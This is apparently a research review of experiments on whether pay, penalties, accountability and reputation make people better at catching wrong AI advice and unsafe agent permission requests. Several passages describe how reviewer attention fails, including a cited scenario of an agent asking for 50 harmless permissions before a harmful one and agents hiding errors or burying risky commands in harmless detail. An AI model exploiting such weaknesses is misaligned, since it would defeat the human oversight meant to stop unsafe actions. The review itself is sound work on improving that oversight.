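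Participants estimated the nightly price of Airbnb apartments in Vienna, with advice from an algorithm trained on thousands of real listings. The advice predicted the true price much better than their own first guesses did, but people on fixed pay didn't use it enough. Someone who cares more about being accurate should therefore give such advice more weight. Wanting to be accurate makes people follow an AI if they consider it reliable and reject it if they consider it unreliable.

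Older experiments had found the reverse. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of the same study, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues contrast their result with work by Arkes and colleagues in 1986 and Ashton in 1990, in which pay led people to waste effort when they should have used a formula. The experiment on predicting student honours was one example. The results may differ because estimating the price of an unfamiliar apartment makes people more aware of how little they know, while people given a formula that is wrong 30% of the time are tempted to try to do better.

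The price experiment suggests a risk in overseeing more reliable AI agents. If an agent's assurances are correct 98% of the time, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible has good reason to rely on them more heavily. Doing so makes the reviewer more likely to approve the rare unsafe request, even though it might improve their average accuracy. Shaw and Nave's participants avoided this trade-off, rejecting more wrong answers while accepting more right ones, but they saw wrong answers often and learned after every question whether they had made a mistake.

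### Errors that a bonus did not uncover

Checking an AI's work against a source document resembles approval more closely than film trivia does. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement under it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and people had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves to control the errors.

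Half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many errors people missed. Beck and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too hard for extra effort to help, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. The bonus was small: because only one in ten would receive it, it was worth an average of 7.5 pence for about nine minutes of work on the tables.

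The kinds of error people caught suggest that difficulty also played a part. They caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77% of those in which the AI had taken a number from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but many people apparently didn't know how to apply them. Similarly, an overseer needs more understanding to judge a safety argument than to read a command.

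People's attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. Some participants had rated their feelings about AI and automation in a survey a week earlier. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. However, four of the seven answers that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so suspicion improved accuracy. If only 2% had been wrong, the same suspicion might have lowered it. The result therefore doesn't establish that sceptics are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

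Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned some people to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's answer. These people rejected fewer answers, including fewer of the wrong ones. A company that makes reviewers explain every block but lets them approve with one click may discourage blocking in the same way. In the threshold model, the extra work counts against blocking, and a bonus of a few pence is unlikely to make up for it.

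### Earlier experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the exit of a large maze with help from a simulated AI. In the fourth of their five experiments, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other half, in random order. They followed the AI's wrong answers less often in the 50-cent half.

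This is a good test of the effect of a larger stake, because the same people faced both payments and nothing else about the mazes changed. But making the answer easier to check had a much larger effect. Half of the participants saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, so they could look for places where it went through a wall. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' statistical model, the estimated effect of the highlighting was 2.47, compared with 0.93 for the fiftyfold increase in pay. This fits the effort model, in which people are more likely to check an answer when checking takes less effort or the stake is higher.

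Another of their experiments used an even clearer display, which turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong answers. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people on modest pay will reject bad advice if they can see at a glance that it is wrong. An agent's explanation of its own request may not make errors that visible, particularly if the agent is trying to hide them.

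*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested the threat of losing money. People read hotel reviews, judged whether each was genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and then made a final decision. One group received a fixed payment, while the other started with potential bonuses and lost 80 cents per mistake on half of the reviews and 10 cents per mistake on the other half.

The data support much less than the abstract's claim that people with more at stake used AI advice more appropriately and were better at rejecting wrong advice. The researchers analysed 85 participants after removing people who had failed attention checks or given other poor-quality data. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the threat of losses, when guessing would give 50%.

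The higher stake also didn't make people better at rejecting wrong advice than fixed pay did. The lower stake made them slightly worse at it, so the higher stake looks protective only in comparison with the lower one. People with the higher stake switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right and they had been wrong. But the effect was so small that a random result from the higher-stake group would be better than one from the other group only about 51% of the time.

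People who can't tell a fake review from a real one have little to gain from trying harder. The penalties may also have been badly suited to the task. The potential bonus on the higher-stakes reviews was $2, so three mistakes used it up, and someone guessing would make four on average. In a second experiment, with 76 people, the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict. Higher stakes again did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice, and Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlighting made the AI too persuasive.

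### How the stakes compare

None of these experiments put more than a few dollars at risk, and few varied the size of a penalty. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, does vary it. The researchers planned to pay 400 people 25 cents for each correct answer in a counting task and deduct 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each mistake, depending on the group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, and participants can choose whether to see its answer and then whether to use it. The researchers expect people who face larger penalties to pay more for access to the AI, which would be another case of higher stakes making AI advice more attractive.

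The table below compares the experiments that measured how people responded to wrong advice. Its last column doesn't give a fair ranking, because the experiments differed in how hard the questions were and how often the AI was wrong. The price experiment is left out because it measured reliance on generally useful advice.

| Experiment | Stake | Effect on following wrong advice | Remaining error |
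|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Requests for advice fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six | 76% of responses wrong |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Right answers rose from 7% to 14% with advice always shown | 79% of responses wrong |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, with feedback | Wrong advice followed fell from 80.0% to 57.7% | 54.5% wrong when the AI was wrong |
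| *When Thinking Pays Off*, targeted bonus | Up to 9 pence per photograph, with the same maximum total pay | Reliance fell from 22.1% to 13.1% where people tend to beat the AI | 42.7% wrong on those photographs |
| *When Thinking Pays Off*, flat bonus | Up to 6 pence per photograph, with the same maximum total pay | Reliance fell from 22.1% to 15.4% where people tend to beat the AI | 51.8% wrong on those photographs |
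| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful change | 18% of digit errors and 69% of rule errors missed |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, Study 4 | 50 cents instead of 1 cent per maze | Lower with the larger bonus | — |
| Haduong and Smith, first experiment | 80 cents lost per mistake, up to $2 | No improvement over fixed pay | 52% of final answers wrong |

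## Staying alert through long runs of safe requests

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, the AI was wrong often enough for an attentive person to become suspicious. But someone who approves an agent's actions may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one, and a stake helps only if it keeps them reading until then.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Neither figure directly measures how well people catch dangerous actions. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and users probably reject many plans only because they want the work done differently. Still, the contrast suggests that people challenge an agent when they read what it has written.

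The company's trial with 1,053 paid testers is more informative, because every tester saw one command that they should have blocked. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat.

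| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. A person who saw only the few requests that a filter flagged as doubtful might do better, since the testers also had to review all the routine ones.

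Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had little to lose, and all of them had the same stake, so the trial can't show whether a larger stake would have kept them alert. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether people became worse at recognising danger during a session or just more willing to approve. The company also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the people who had already clicked through 50 prompts may just have been the fastest clickers. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to approve actions constantly won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands.

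In Anthropic's data from real use, users' own work was at risk. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so the comparison is weaker than the trial. But it provides no evidence that having real work at stake makes manual approval as safe as auto mode's classifier.

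### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared for the rare moments when they must step in. They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident, skimmable summaries that make users check even less.

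Higher stakes can't make users review a request more carefully if they never see it, and many users eventually choose not to be asked for permission. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Some prompts also give too little information for attention to help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The commands in Anthropic's trial were clearly dangerous, so uninformative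 prompts can't explain most of what the testers missed.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, who said their scrutiny of agents depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. People may not behave as they say, though. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent did more than it should have, a person had usually approved it explicitly.

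*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. For instance, an agent with a harmful aim could ask for 50 harmless permissions before asking for the one it wanted.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Two well-studied effects could explain why the testers missed so much. The vigilance decrement is the tendency for people to perform worse the longer they keep watch. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long the person has been working. Both effects apply to a reviewer late in a session of safe requests.

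Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task, in which people looked for tools against a cluttered background. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers.

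The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up searching sooner. A reviewer might similarly dismiss an odd file path as probably harmless, or approve a command after reading only its first few words. Giving up early can't be the whole explanation, because in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), people monitored a moving display continuously and had no separate images to give up on.

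*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices.

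Part of this shift is rational. If half of all requests are unsafe, a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should miss about 16% of the unsafe ones. If only 2% are unsafe, the same reviewer should miss about 83%, because a suspicious-looking request is now much more likely to be a false alarm. People usually adjust their thresholds less than this, but the calculation shows why even a competent reviewer might approve most of the unsafe requests they see. The reviewer would return to missing 16% if they treated an unsafe approval as 49 times as bad as a wrongful block, but they would then block about 155 safe requests for every 1,000 requests reviewed.

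Feedback protected people from a consistently wrong chatbot in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect larger. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback is even more lopsided for reviewers of agent actions, because they hear about their wrongful blocks far more often than their unsafe approvals, and this encourages them to approve.

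### Paying people to find rare targets

The threshold model predicts that rewarding people for finding rare targets, or penalising them for missing them, should counteract the shift. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) tested this in *Homo economicus in visual search* by varying how often targets appeared and the rewards and penalties for detecting or missing them. People detected fewer targets when targets were rarer, but larger rewards for detection could restore their performance. Their choices came close to maximising their expected reward, once the researchers accounted for people not valuing twice the money twice as much.

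Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, made the task more like real screening by having people look for three targets under a time limit. When people earned more points towards a £25 lottery for finding the rarer targets, they found them faster and missed fewer of them than when every target earned the same. But rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite two studies, by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist, whose results contradict those of Navalpakkam and colleagues. Rewards probably reduce the low-prevalence effect in some tasks, but an employer can't count on them to remove it.

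Kunar and colleagues looked at motives other than money. They showed 60 untrained people 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer, and gave some of the participants invented feedback about their performance. Those told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%, went on to miss fewer but raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell cancers from normal scans didn't change. Being told they were better than average had no effect. A threat to reviewers' professional pride might similarly make them quicker to flag requests without improving their judgment.

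In another experiment, Kunar and colleagues stressed the task's medical importance to some volunteers, who missed fewer cancers than those who hadn't heard this. The volunteers' pay didn't depend on any particular image, and their answers affected no patients. Reminding reviewers who would be harmed might therefore help them stay alert, even if they have no personal stake. Having people sign a pledge to do their best worked less reliably, since it helped them search for letters but not for cancers.

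### Whether pay slows the decline

A reward could make a reviewer more attentive throughout a session without slowing the decline in their performance. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these two effects in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. People watched photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a key for each city, which made up 90% of the pictures, and do nothing for each mountain.

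An earlier study by the same researchers compared an unrewarded group with groups that could earn money or finish sooner by doing well. The rewarded groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy declined just as fast.

People may become less alert during a long task because their attention runs out, or because they shift it elsewhere once the task is no longer worth the effort. Small losses for each error don't distinguish between these explanations, because the amount still at stake shrinks as the task goes on. If someone can lose up to $18 over ten minutes, in steps of 25 cents, only about $3.60 can still be lost after eight minutes.

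Esterman and colleagues therefore compared these small losses with a single large one. In the new version, people would lose the whole $18 if they pressed the key for one particular mountain, marked by a green border. They believed this mountain could appear at any moment, but it always appeared after ten minutes, so the full amount was at stake throughout the period the researchers analysed.

| Stake | When people did this version | Change in *d′* per minute |
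|---|---|---|
| None | First | −0.105 |
| 25 cents lost per error | First | −0.08 |
| 25 cents lost per error | Second | −0.07 |
| One possible loss of $18 | First, in one group | −0.105 |
| One possible loss of $18 | First, in another group | −0.03 (not significant) |
| One possible loss of $18 | Second, in three groups | −0.01, −0.003 and +0.02 (none significant) |

Pay raises the overall level of attention, but small running losses don't slow its decline. A single large loss that could come at any time does seem to slow it, most reliably in people who have already practised the task. Practice alone can't explain this, because people who faced the small losses second still got worse. Each group had only 18 people, though, and the task lasted ten minutes, much less than a working day.

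Other evidence also suggests that tired people can still pay closer attention. Esterman and colleagues describe an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which people's performance fell over two hours, then recovered when the experimenters introduced a reward. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, money improved accuracy and speed only after people's vigilance had dropped. A bonus might therefore help more late in a shift than at the start, although a break might work as well.

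The decline doesn't always appear, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, and Kunar and colleagues cite evidence that it may be absent when professionals read real mammograms. These readers know that a missed cancer could kill someone, which may help keep them alert. But they also have training and working conditions that laboratory volunteers lack, so we can't tell from this evidence how much their sense of the stakes contributes.

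### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports compensate for the rarity of real threats partly by showing screeners artificial ones. Threat image projection software, which many countries require, adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was artificial. Managers use the results to monitor individual screeners, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

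*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found higher detection rates in airports with the planted-target system than in those without it. Screeners also said the system made their job more engaging. Airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, so laboratory experiments are a better way to test the effect of planted targets.

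Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one half of the session, they mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and told the students afterwards where each extra T had been. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. That looks better than the false feedback Kunar and colleagues used, which reduced misses but increased false alarms. But false alarms in Becker's study were so rare to begin with that a small increase would have been hard to detect.

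The benefit depends on what the planted targets look like. In another experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os, and 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. Their detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, an increase that could have been due to chance. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's gaze towards things that resembled them. A company that tested its reviewers only with commands that delete files might therefore train them to look for deletions and overlook a command that uploads customer data.

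Planting targets without giving feedback still helped people find the more common kind, apparently because it changed how often they expected to see one. Stakes may do less to change that expectation. Being watched resembles having one's reputation at stake, and Becker and colleagues cite a study by Miyazaki in which video recording people as they searched improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

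Planting enough unsafe requests to change a reviewer's expectations could take up a lot of the reviewer's time. If 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, an employer would have to add about 89 unsafe ones to raise the share to 10%. The effort may also be better spent elsewhere. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

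### A large penalty for a rare event

Suppose that a developer sees 200 prompts a day, or 50,000 in a working year. One in 10,000 is dangerous, and the employer traces one in five unsafe approvals back to the person responsible. If the penalty is $10,000, a developer who approves everything will pay it once a year on average. That comes to only 20 cents per prompt, which is less than the 30 cents' worth of time and effort that a check took in the earlier example. Over a year, checking every prompt would take $15,000 worth of effort to avoid an average loss of $10,000.

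A penalty of $20,000 would make checking worthwhile, but only if the developer knew these odds. They would have to guess them from experience, and someone who approved everything would get through about 92% of months without a penalty. After a few such months, they might well conclude that the danger was half as common as it is, and that checking wasn't worth the effort. If Navalpakkam and colleagues are right about how people experience money, doubling the penalty may also feel like less than doubling it. The employer can't keep raising the penalty as dangerous requests become rarer, because an employee can lose a job only once.

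The $18 loss in Esterman's experiment was tiny by comparison, but participants knew that the decisive picture would appear within minutes and that they would certainly lose the money if they made a mistake. A penalty that might arrive next year, for one click among tens of thousands, gives a reviewer little reason to read each prompt. If one prompt in 100 were a planted test, the reviewer would see two tests a day, and losing $30 for each one missed would be enough to justify a 30-cent check of each prompt.

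## Accountability and reputation: better judgment or safer-looking judgment

Reviewers who expect that they may have to justify any approval have a stake in every request, which a penalty for a rare disaster doesn't give them. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. It works mostly through reputation, because people want to look competent to whoever might ask. They can do that by judging well or by choosing whatever will be easiest to defend.

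### When having to explain improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on accountability and found that it can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People were most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to answer to an audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to care about accuracy, and more about how people reached a judgment than about which judgment they reached. It had to seem reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason for asking.

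The timing of accountability matters because people defend opinions they already hold. In one experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case in different orders. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. So did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. Those who knew from the start avoided this mistake. Similarly, a reviewer who hears about an audit after approving a request has more reason to defend the approval than to reconsider it.

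If people know what the audience thinks, they can satisfy it by agreeing. Tetlock also had people write down their thoughts on issues such as capital punishment before explaining their position to somebody. When they knew whether this person was liberal or conservative, they shifted their stated opinion toward that person's views. When they didn't know, they considered more sides of the issue, presumably because an objection could come from any of them.

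Professionals seem to adapt to their audience too. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with real staff from advertising agencies, in which accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information acceptable to the groups they answered to instead of the most accurate information. A release reviewer usually knows that the chief executive hopes to launch on time, so having to explain a decision to the chief executive may lead the reviewer to conform.

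The other conditions are about what counts as a good answer. An audience interested only in the verdict encourages people to justify it, while one that asks about their reasoning gives them a reason to examine that reasoning. People who think the questioner can't tell good reasons from bad ones can give an answer that only sounds plausible, and people who find the questions intrusive may ignore or resist them.

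Thinking harder can still lead to mistakes. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from one useful fact, sometimes mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made everyone's predictions less extreme, especially those of accountable people, probably because they were trying to use all the information they had. An agent that buries a risky command in harmless background information might exploit the same conscientiousness.

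### Missed events and bad advice from an automated aid

People who use automated aids make two kinds of error because of them. They miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it. Approving an unsafe request because the agent calls it safe is close to the second kind.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured both kinds of error among 80 students who performed a simulated flying task. Half of them had an aid that failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the instruments contradicting the aid were always right. They still performed better overall than the other students, because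 the aid was usually correct.

These students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overselling doesn't explain why they relied on it. They probably relied on it because checking took attention, and in that case the effort model predicts that having something at stake should help.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with a similar task. They held different groups of students accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked a moving target, and held one group accountable for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and wrongly followed advice less often, while accountability for response times or tracking had no such effect.

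The effect of accountability therefore depends largely on what people have to answer for. If a manager asks reviewers only why the queue is so long, they have a reason to work faster but no reason to check more. The students could also check the aid against instruments that were always right, but reviewers often have nothing so reliable to consult.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because people who answer for their work every day have little to gain from an experimenter's reminder. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and pilots who feel accountable may simply be more careful people.

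### Answering for the process or for the result

An employer can hold a reviewer accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, compared the two in tasks where people estimated probabilities. Some aspects of people's judgments improved when they expected to explain their procedure. There was no such improvement when they expected to be assessed only on results, and their judgments became noisier on some measures. One explanation is that worrying about a result you can't fully control adds stress without helping you work out what to do differently.

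Later experiments made the advantage of process accountability look narrower. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability helped when each clue added a fixed amount to the right answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Many approvals are of the second type. For example, deleting a folder of temporary files is harmless, but the same command is disastrous if the folder holds the only copy of a customer database, so a reviewer can't just add up the warning signs.

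The ranking reversed in a ten-month tournament where researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge with others. Forecasters who answered for both did better than those who answered only for their reasoning.

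The forecasters made many predictions and found out within months which ones were right, so they could learn something about their methods from their scores. Release reviewers get too few results for that, and one bad outcome could be bad luck. Outcome accountability seems better suited to action reviewers, if someone finds out which of their approvals were unsafe. If nobody does, only process accountability is available, but a reviewer can produce a tidy record without understanding the request.

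### Tennis umpires after Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis is a rare setting where researchers can study how experts respond when their mistakes are made public, because cameras record where every ball lands, independently of the umpires' calls. From 2006, players could challenge a call and have the Hawk-Eye system check it. If the call was wrong, a large screen showed the mistake to the whole stadium. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared umpires' initial calls in 109 matches where players could not make these challenges and 589 matches where they could.

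| Type of ball | Change in the rate of wrong calls (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Out by less than 20 mm (wrongly called in) | +8.6 |
| In by less than 20 mm (wrongly called out) | −4.1 |
| All balls within 100 mm of the line | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Serves within 20 mm | +7.3 |
| Serves 20 to 100 mm away | −1.7 |
| Other shots within 20 mm | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Other shots 20 to 100 mm away | −2.0 |

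Under public exposure, umpires became more likely to call a close ball in, which is a shift in threshold in the terms used for reviewers. They wrongly called more balls in and fewer balls out. These changes offset each other in the total, which shows little difference or perhaps a slight improvement. The 4.1-point fall alone could be chance, but the contrast between the two sides of the line is statistically significant.

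The last four rows suggest that umpires may have also tried harder. They made fewer mistakes on balls that landed a little further from the line, where extra concentration can help, but did worse on the closest serves, which travel at about 150 km/h. This fits the evidence from paid puzzles, where effort improved judgment only when people were already able to solve them.

Umpires favoured "in" probably because the two mistakes have different consequences. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, the correction usually just gives the point to the other player. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, and the chair umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it. Almog and colleagues found that umpires also adjusted more after the crowd had seen a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call.

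If umpires had only wanted to be overruled as rarely as possible, they should have shifted the other way and called more balls out, because review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls near the line and only 22% of wrong "out" calls. If they otherwise minded the two mistakes equally, being overruled on an "out" call would have to be at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as being overruled on an "in" call to explain what they did. How much a possible mistake affects behaviour therefore depends on how bad it would be to have it exposed, as well as how likely that is.

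Tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they observed both with and without it, the contrast between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer significant. The adjustments within matches make the explanation more credible because they don't depend on comparing different tournaments.

Baseball shows a similar pattern. In 2026, Major League Baseball let players challenge umpires' ball and strike calls before an automated system. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.1 million calls from twelve seasons. Umpires' boundary for strikes moved towards the automated one by more than earlier trends would predict, but their consistency in applying it mostly continued its existing trend. After a public reversal, umpires briefly adjusted their calls near the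 same edge of the zone, but the change didn't reliably last into the next game. The league also changed its definition of the strike zone that year, so the challenges may not explain the whole shift.

### Radiologists who fear a lawsuit

Radiologists who read screening mammograms make a decision much like an approval when they either clear a woman or recall her for more tests. A missed cancer is the equivalent of an unsafe approval, and it can lead to a lawsuit. AHRQ's *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a summary from a US government health agency, describes a survey of 124 American radiologists by Joann Elmore and colleagues. Three quarters worried about the effect of lawsuits on mammography, and 58.5% said their concern had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended a biopsy.

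Radiologists also overestimated their risk of being sued. DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging* reports that in 2002 they put their chance of being sued within five years at 41%, although only 8% had reported a claim in the previous five. People respond to the penalty they expect, which a developer who has never seen a dangerous command may underestimate and a profession that constantly talks about lawsuits can overestimate.

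American radiologists do recall far more women than European ones. Kemp Jacobsen, O'Meara and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing sensitivity and specificity of screening mammography*, compared American screening with two Danish programmes. These are the figures for women's first screens:

| | Women recalled | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.6% | 91.8% | 83.2% |
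| Copenhagen | 4.3% | 90.5% | 96.6% |
| Funen | 3.1% | 92.5% | 97.9% |

The Americans recalled at least four times as many women and caught about the same share of cancers. At later screens they caught a smaller share, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the time since the previous screen. UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003) describes a similar comparison with Britain, in which American women were twice as likely to be recalled, with no substantial gain in detection.

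Fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. If Copenhagen's radiologists had lowered their threshold until they recalled as many healthy women as the Americans did, signal detection theory predicts that they would have caught about 98% of cancers. The Americans caught 91.8%, so they also seem to have been less able to tell cancers from healthy tissue, unless the women or their scans differed. Experience is one possible reason. Radiologists had to read at least 480 mammograms a year in the United States and 5,000 in Britain. UCSF's researchers mention lawsuits as another possibility, but they call it speculation.

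Comparisons among American radiologists don't support the lawsuit explanation either. Elmore and colleagues found that neither past claims nor worry about lawsuits were associated with higher recall rates, whatever the radiologists said about themselves. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist factors influence mammography recall rates* describes a study of 61,198 mammograms in which worry about lawsuits was again unrelated to recall, while radiologists with less experience recalled more women. That study had only 13 radiologists, too few to rule out a moderate effect. If nearly every American radiologist is worried, comparing the more and less worried ones could also miss an effect they all share.

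The evidence shows many more false alarms with little or no gain in detection, but it doesn't show that the threat of lawsuits caused them. Britain's health service set targets for both high detection and low recall, so its programmes had to answer for missed cases as well as false alarms.

### Which mistakes come to light

A reputation suffers only from mistakes that somebody notices. Suppose that an unsafe approval, once discovered, embarrasses a reviewer 15 times as much as a wrongful block does. If the reviewer cares only about embarrassment, the threshold depends on how often each mistake comes to light:

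| What comes to light | The reviewer blocks when harm seems likelier than |
|---|---|
| Every mistake | 6.25% |
| One unsafe approval in five, every wrongful block | 25% |
| Every unsafe approval, one wrongful block in five | 1.3% |

Approving an agent's actions resembles the middle row, because wrongful blocks are much easier to notice than unsafe approvals. Concern for reputation could therefore make reviewers more willing to approve actions, even if everyone agrees that unsafe approvals are far worse.

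It is harder to say which way concern for reputation pushes a reviewer in release decisions. If a released model causes a disaster, everyone will want to know who approved it, but if the reviewer blocks a model, nobody can prove it would have been safe. A reviewer concerned about their public reputation therefore has a reason to block. Colleagues inside the company, however, see the delay and lost revenue immediately, and they may blame the reviewer without proof that the decision was wrong.

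Elected judges face a one-sided version of this problem. A defendant who commits a crime while on bail can become a campaign issue, whereas nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and that they went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so there was little sign that the judges' greater strictness under scrutiny made the public safer.

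### Following the AI as a defence

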